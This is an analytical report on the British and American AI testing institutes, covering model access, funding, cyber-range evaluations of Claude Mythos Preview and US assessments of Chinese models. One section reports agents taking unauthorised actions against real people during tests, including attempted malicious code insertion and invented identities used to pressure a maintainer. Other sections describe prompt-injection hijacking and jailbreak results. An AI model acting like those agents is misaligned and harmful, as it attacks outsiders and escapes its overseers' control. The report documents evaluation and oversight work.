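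By the official's account, Britain had to wait its turn. This makes some sense, because if a model can find flaws in American networks, it is safer to let few people use it until someone has repaired them. But waiting makes British findings late, and they could lose much of their value. According to UK AISI's list of announcements, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models. That agreement did not prevent the delay in 2026, when the request came from a White House office with different priorities.

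In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers to "retain" early access, and credited conversations at the UN and at a gathering of AI companies that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, described the UK's access as a reversal of American policy and cited the Telegraph's account that Narayan had lobbied for it.

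When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

His caution was justified. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not specify all the models under evaluation. Narayan named one from Google, whereas the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of the reversal describe conversations but mention no signed commitment. Britain had apparently regained access, but its access to American models now depended on the goodwill of the White House as well as the developer.

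### Staff and money

UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Transformer reports that it has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, which would give CAISI about 30, and almost six times the funding. AP reports a larger funding gap, with UK AISI's budget about eight times CAISI's allocation.

The two comparisons differ mainly in which American funds they include. AP counts the $10m a year that Congress allocates to the centre. Transformer counts about $15m for 2026, because it adds half of a $10m loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Neither gives the British figure it used, but Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66m. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, that is $88m, or 5.9 times the larger American figure and 8.8 times the smaller one.

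Transformer's ratio is the better guide to what CAISI could spend on testing in 2026, while AP's is the better guide to how much regular funding it has. The New York Times report compares £360m of British government backing with CAISI's $10m for one year, which is misleading because £360m is more than five times UK AISI's annual budget and so must cover several years.

The earlier break-even example used an invented budget of £55m. With the real budget of £66m a year and the same invented gain of £11m per decision, UK AISI would have to inform six decisions a year to break even if ministers always listened, and twelve if they listened half the time. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would invest another £120m in the institute, nearly two years' spending at the current rate, so it will soon have more spending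 to justify.

Money does not entirely solve the staffing problem. UK AISI pays employees below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

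People with this expertise often have ties to the companies they will test. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining and so missed a large rise in its value. A past connection with Anthropic ended a director's tenure in Washington within days.

### CAISI's directors and the bills in Congress

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. According to the Washington Post, cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, this was because officials realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A former employee of a company under test may have a conflict of interest, but Hogarth's sale of his shares shows that there are milder remedies than dismissal. A researcher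 at an AI company might reasonably conclude from this that a job at CAISI was not worth the risk.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, though a Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took charge of CAISI as well.

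UK AISI's leadership changed too. Its interim director in the spring was Adam Beaumont, a former senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. De Zoete had succeeded him by September, and by the end of November there were two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The American turnover is more worrying because CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government, and for months companies have had no permanent director to deal with.

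The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law, so that an administration could not abolish it on its own. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

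Obernolte called $20m "insufficient" and proposed $100m, but withdrew the amendment. Transformer explains that a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding $20m. Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. With $20m, CAISI would still have less than a quarter of UK AISI's present budget, whereas $100m would be slightly more than UK AISI has.

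The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100m and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license private organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to retain a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft lost Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws. By July nobody had introduced it in Congress.

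Of the two, the AI Security and Innovation Act had made more progress, but it would do less about access. According to Transformer, it would let CAISI continue its present work with more stability and a little more money. That should help with recruitment, but CAISI would apparently have no more power than it has now to make a developer hand over a model.

### Whether voluntary access makes testers soft

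An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. In a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that UK AISI had early access because it was "very well respected by developers". Taylor describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

The institute's defenders can answer that it publishes results that developers would rather not see. According to the New York Times report, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of its cyber tests. At the time, both companies were about to release new models that the institute would want to test.

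Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of that report, but the White House request explains the decision better than resentment over the report does. Although resentment can't be ruled out, Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, and OpenAI, which had received the same bad publicity, still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra.

Still, published criticism is only partial evidence of independence, because UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Outsiders can't tell whether it has toned down or dropped a finding to protect a relationship. The informational defence depends more on what officials hear privately than on what the public reads. An institute that was tactful in public but blunt with ministers would still be doing the job its defenders claim for it, though Parliament would have trouble verifying what ministers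 had been told.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so its defenders have less evidence to cite. Some critics told AP they feared findings could be "altered or muted" to suit the technology industry now that staff were reporting to a White House office. If that happened, the pressure would come from the government, and a legal right to test models would not remove it.

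The charge that testers are soft on developers is therefore plausible but unproven. UK AISI's August report is evidence against the claim that dependence on developers keeps testers quiet, but that dependence may still influence which results they publish and how they word them.

### Signs that access is failing

The clearest sign that an institute is losing access would be a major release it had not tested beforehand, as happened with Mythos 5.1. One such case may have an innocent explanation, but several in a row from the same developer would be hard to excuse. It would also be a bad sign if a developer began supplying only the public versions of its models, or supplied models too late for testers to finish before release.

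Some of this shows up in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the lack of CAISI findings in the cards proves little. If new cards also stopped mentioning UK AISI, that would suggest that it was losing access or had less time to work.

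An institute could report a rising number of evaluations even as it lost access to models or skilled staff. If developers stopped sharing unreleased models, it could test products already on sale and open-weight models instead. A team that lost its best specialists might still complete as many tests but find less.

Parliament is badly placed to notice any of this while ministers decline to say which models the institute has tested. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A committee could instead ask for a confidential list of major releases showing when the institute received each model, how long it had before release, and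 whether the developer had reduced the safeguards.

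## Testing a model before release: the British evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before such models became common. UK AISI, which had also tested an early version, published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

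### Turning a claim into a question

Officials had some reason to doubt Anthropic. Critics likened the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 claim that its GPT-2 model was too powerful to release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood also reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. But if Anthropic was right, attackers might soon have the same abilities, and Britain had little time to repair its networks.

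UK AISI measured whether the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, leaving the company's motives aside. It could make this comparison because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. Its testers began by questioning models in a chat window, then moved on to practical challenges and later to simulated attacks on whole networks as the models improved. Ministers could see how far the new model had advanced by comparing its score with older models' scores on the same test, whereas they would have learned very little from a single score on a new test.

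### Security challenges and a simulated network

In the practical "capture the flag" challenges, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to retrieve the text. UK AISI sorts these challenges into four levels of difficulty. The hardest would normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at this level 73% of the time.

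Each challenge tests one skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine many. UK AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network on which it can measure a whole attack. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from scouting the network to controlling all of it, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

The institute limits how long the model can work by giving it a budget of tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. On The Last Ones, the budget was 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost between $2,500 and $12,500.

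A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so UK AISI let Mythos Preview try ten times. It took over the whole network in three attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May the institute added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, which appear in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

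| Model | Full completions of The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 in 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 in 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 in 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 in 10 | – |

Each model made only ten attempts, so the three completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. If three completions had fallen at random among the twenty attempts by Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, all three would have gone to the same model about one time in five. The six-step gap between the models' averages is stronger evidence, as is Mythos Preview's success on the separate challenges.

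The later version's six completions, twice as many as the first version's, are weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would have more than a one in three chance of differing by at least that much. Other evidence comes from UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, and the later version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

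UK AISI had cautioned that the first failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range that simulated ordinary IT systems. The later success showed that a model's abilities can change substantially while its name stays the same, so a government that tests each model only once may rely on an out-of-date result.

### What the range leaves out

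The Last Ones has no security staff watching the network and lacks defensive software that companies often use. The model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts with access to the network and instructions to attack, so the test doesn't measure whether it could get in by itself or would attack without being told to.

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. The institute said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

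The lack of defenders on the range affects what the success rate means for a real company. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Nothing on the range stops a model from trying again, but in a real company the first failed attempt might alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. A 30% success rate could therefore mean that an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed against an organisation that never checks its network, but is much less of a danger to one that does.

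The limited token budget probably made the test understate the model's ability, because UK AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised the score. The two errors have opposite effects on the score, and the results do not show which is larger.

The finding is most useful to a government where real networks resemble the range. A small public body with out-of-date software and nobody monitoring its systems has more to learn from it than a large bank. UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs. This was good advice before Mythos Preview existed, so the evaluation adds value only if organisations follow the advice sooner or more thoroughly because of it.

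UK AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges, partly because its current ones are becoming too easy. Once the best models complete a range almost every time, the institute can no longer use it to tell which of them is more capable.

### From separate tests to a trend

The baseline for the April results is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the institute published in December 2025 after two years of testing. The report covers far more than hacking.

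| What UK AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Score on open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts in 2022 | About 60% above them in 2025 |
| Success on simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
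| Time an expert needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a different system released six months later |

The last row is the encouraging one, though every system's safeguards eventually failed. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet.

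In December, UK AISI also reported that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. On one range, they were improving at the easiest of the first three tasks but seldom completed the other two. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones. Officials who had relied on what models could do in December would have been surprised, and the institute's founders had hoped to prevent such surprises. An estimate of how fast models are improving can give officials some warning.

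To make one, UK AISI uses a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks and assigns each the time that an expert would need for it. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's results, it then estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, called its time horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. UK AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits a curve that assumes steady doubling:

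H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. A horizon that starts at 16 minutes reaches about 45 minutes after a year if it doubles every eight months, and about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

UK AISI has estimated both rates. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* presented roughly the same figure as an upper bound. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, close to the five months that Narayan later quoted in Parliament. The new estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps before answering. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts in early 2023, so the new estimate may be lower partly because it leaves out the slower early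 years.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate implied. UK AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

The 4.7-month estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests models on software tasks, provide some independent support, implying a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

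The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six of UK AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the institute could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model began to fail. The model was limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of its token budget on The Last Ones. UK AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon. The figures are therefore useful for judging the pace of change but of little use for estimating what an attacker with a large token budget could do.

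### What Anthropic had already told the government

Much of the evidence was available without UK AISI's publication. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's own tests in detail. In one test, Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Human reviewers checked 198 of the flaws the model reported and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

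Outsiders could check little of this. Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld reports, which would let them prove later that they had the reports in April. But an official who had to decide that week whether to believe the company could not use the hashes to check its claims.

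Even the result on the range was partly public. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had tested an early version on private cyber ranges, and that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic did not name the partner, but its account closely matches UK AISI's, including the failure on a range for operational technology and the conclusion about small, weakly defended networks. Anthropic wrote that the attack would take an expert over 10 hours, which is compatible with UK AISI's figure of 20.

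The institute's publication added the number of attempts, the average number of steps and the scores of other developers' models. Without these details, a reader of the card could not tell whether the model completed the attack nearly every time or once in a hundred attempts. Anthropic's own tests compared Mythos Preview mainly with the company's earlier models, so officials could not tell from them how far it was ahead of OpenAI's.

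It is harder to say how much credit the institute deserves for the finding. If UK AISI was the unnamed partner, the passage in the system card came from its work, and we can't assume Anthropic would have reported the same thing without it. If the partner was someone else, UK AISI mostly made an already public result easier for ministers to believe.

UK AISI's published tests showed that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in systems built for testing. They did not cover Anthropic's most alarming claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in software that people use every day. To assess that claim, officials still depended on Anthropic and on the organisations repairing the flaws. The institute said it would go on to track how such models perform on real systems.

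Narayan summarised the result more simply as finance officials prepared to discuss the threat to banks. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, he said the institute's researchers had found Mythos to be the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". Ministers also cited the evaluation in an open letter to businesses. Narayan's phrase is accurate and easy to remember, but it only compares Mythos with other models. A banker who heard nothing else would not know that the test network had no defenders.

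The government may have learned more from the later result for GPT-5.5 than from the first one for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. Results from UK AISI's range support the comparison between the models, since GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about ability, because harm also depends on safeguards and on what attackers choose to do.

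If the sceptics are right that the two models were about equal, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model gave defenders only a little extra time. A government can find this out only if someone runs the same test on competing companies' models. Testers have since used the same range to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### The agents that acted outside the test

The 19 unauthorised actions that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026 happened in July, while the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times as agents that could use tools and take many actions without a person approving each one. The developers' misuse filters were off, and the agents had internet access so they could download what they needed. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

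According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff soon found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It had invented identities to pressure the real person responsible for approving changes, but that person refused. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour. In its review, it traced the 19 actions, all on the live internet and directed at real people and organisations, to ten runs. It found no evidence that the actions had caused real-world harm.

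Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures do not reliably show how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

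This discovery was important because the institute's scored tests measure what a model can do when told to attack, whereas these agents chose targets nobody had given them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions. A government that worries only about criminals misusing a model would overlook this danger, which could also arise inside a company that uses such agents for its own work.

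The institute's own mistakes make the behaviour harder to interpret. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and UK AISI could not be sure when they understood that their targets were real. But some agents did the same even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour.

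The incident also made people targets of a government experiment they had never agreed to take part in, and in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. UK AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. Any estimate of the institute's value has to subtract the expected harm from accidents like this one.

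According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it detected the activity, and cut off all access to the models it had been testing. It later published its account so that other testers could learn from it, and said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR.

UK AISI is now restricting internet access on its ranges, adding live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. The restrictions may make its measurements less realistic, because human attackers can use the whole internet, which is why the institute had given agents access to it. Live monitoring reduces realism less, because testers can let an agent try things freely and stop it if it starts to attack someone outside the test, provided they notice in time.

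## Testing foreign models: the US evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost model that rattled global markets (International Business Times Australia, *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?*). A government testing body could have helped establish how good R1 was, but CAISI did not publish its evaluation until the end of September.

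President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results "as appropriate". The passage that Khanna (2026) quotes in a letter to the commerce secretary names only one subject for these evaluations, the models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI's other duties were broader and included assessing foreign models' abilities, their security flaws and how many people use them.

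CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models by the end of July 2026, one of them with UK AISI, and it published a sixth in September. In these reports, "security" means how well a model resists outsiders who try to turn it against its own user, and "safeguards" refers to whether it refuses dangerous requests from the user.

### Why CAISI needs no permission

The weights of the DeepSeek and Z.ai models were public, so CAISI could download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and run them on cloud servers it controlled, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The companies could not refuse or delay the testing, or choose which version CAISI saw.

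CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, although paying to use them on the developers' servers would have been easier. Using those servers would have sent every test question through a Chinese company's computers, and a benchmark is worth much less once a developer can train on it. The company could also have changed the model or its filters partway through the tests. A downloaded copy stays the same, and it is what a business or a criminal could download too. People who use a developer's own app are not using that copy, and CAISI warned that tests of the developers' services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

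Testers who host a model themselves also have to set it up properly, or it will look less capable than it is. Before relying on its setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on a science benchmark. It made similar checks on GLM-5.2 in science and mathematics. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so a tester who wanted the model to look bad could have left it out.

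### DeepSeek in September 2025

In the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results.

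The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. This is useful to a buyer, who can choose that model, but a comparison with one American product is weak evidence about American prices in general.

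The security tests measured how often AI agents followed malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in an email or document. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on their users' passwords. NIST's summary gave only the ratio, not the two rates. A rise from 1% to 12% would matter less to a user than one from 8% to 96%.

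The safeguards result is easier to interpret. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get round refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Both can be true if DeepSeek started from a low base, but a reader who saw only the download figure would misjudge where the market was heading.

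The researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The commerce secretary was less cautious in NIST's announcement.

### Two shorter reports, on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though "only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1". It scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software engineering. On CVE-Bench, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5 and 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1.

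CAISI wrote that Kimi's improvement was modest "in particular" in hacking and mathematics. Yet in CAISI's own results, Kimi gained most in those two areas. Its average score across the benchmarks rose by about seven percentage points in each, compared with one or two points in software and science. On one mathematics benchmark, Kimi scored higher than every other model in the comparison, including GPT-5. CAISI may have meant that the improvement was clearest in hacking and mathematics, but a hurried official could easily have read the sentence to mean that it was smallest there.

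The censorship results depended heavily on language. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company with English-speaking customers would therefore see little of the censorship that a Chinese-speaking user would meet. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so it warned readers not to compare the scores directly with those in the first report.

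Kimi's first-month downloads from Hugging Face were 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one company can serve thousands of people from a single copy.

DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in April 2026. DeepSeek's published scores put it roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, a gap whose calculation is open to dispute. These were the scores on CAISI's nine benchmarks:

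| Benchmark and subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
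| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on one science benchmark. Its large deficits are in the first three rows, and DeepSeek's own report had covered none of those tests. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's measurements on them. But developers are much less likely to have trained their models on the answers, which would explain why a model did worse on these tests than on well-known ones. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out picking tests because DeepSeek had failed them, though readers still have to judge whether it chose well. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks, so that score is less certain than it looks.

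This time DeepSeek did better on cost. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The price rule excludes expensive American models from the start, so this method cannot show that a Chinese model does the same work for a tiny fraction of their price. UK AISI made such a comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found V4 Pro comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On the short tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. CAISI's figure suits a company looking for the cheapest American substitute, but UK AISI's is more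 useful for understanding why businesses are leaving expensive American models.

### GLM-5.2 and the difference between ability and refusal

CAISI's July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long and gives far more detail than its web pages on the previous two models. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

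One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of that software and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the software to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

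CAISI ran these tests of ability with the American developers' system-level safeguards off. These are filters, separate from the model, that block dangerous requests or answers. All the models were still trained to refuse some requests. For the security and safeguards tests, CAISI used the American models with the filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who had downloaded them would run them.

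GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had the year before. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The second test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, so it is weak evidence about the many other ways an attacker could reach an agent.

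In the safeguards tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not openly state a malicious purpose, it never refused to build an attack. An attacker could therefore get help by not mentioning his motive. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

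Even a perfect score would have given limited assurance of safety, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they download. CAISI therefore treated its results as a lower bound on how easily a model could be misused.

In separate tests, UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. UK AISI thought it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them. Tests of any foreign model may underestimate it in the same way if the developer does not help the testers.

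### Kimi K3, tested with Britain

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported on it on 23 July, before that deadline. Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of hacking tests, and they called the assessment preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives these results for ExploitBench and for The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April:

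| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which means that an attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever achieving it, because the benchmark gives credit for earlier milestones. The leading American models achieved it in almost half the tasks. The percentages understate the importance of this difference, since an attack that only crashes a browser is much less useful to a criminal than one that takes it over.

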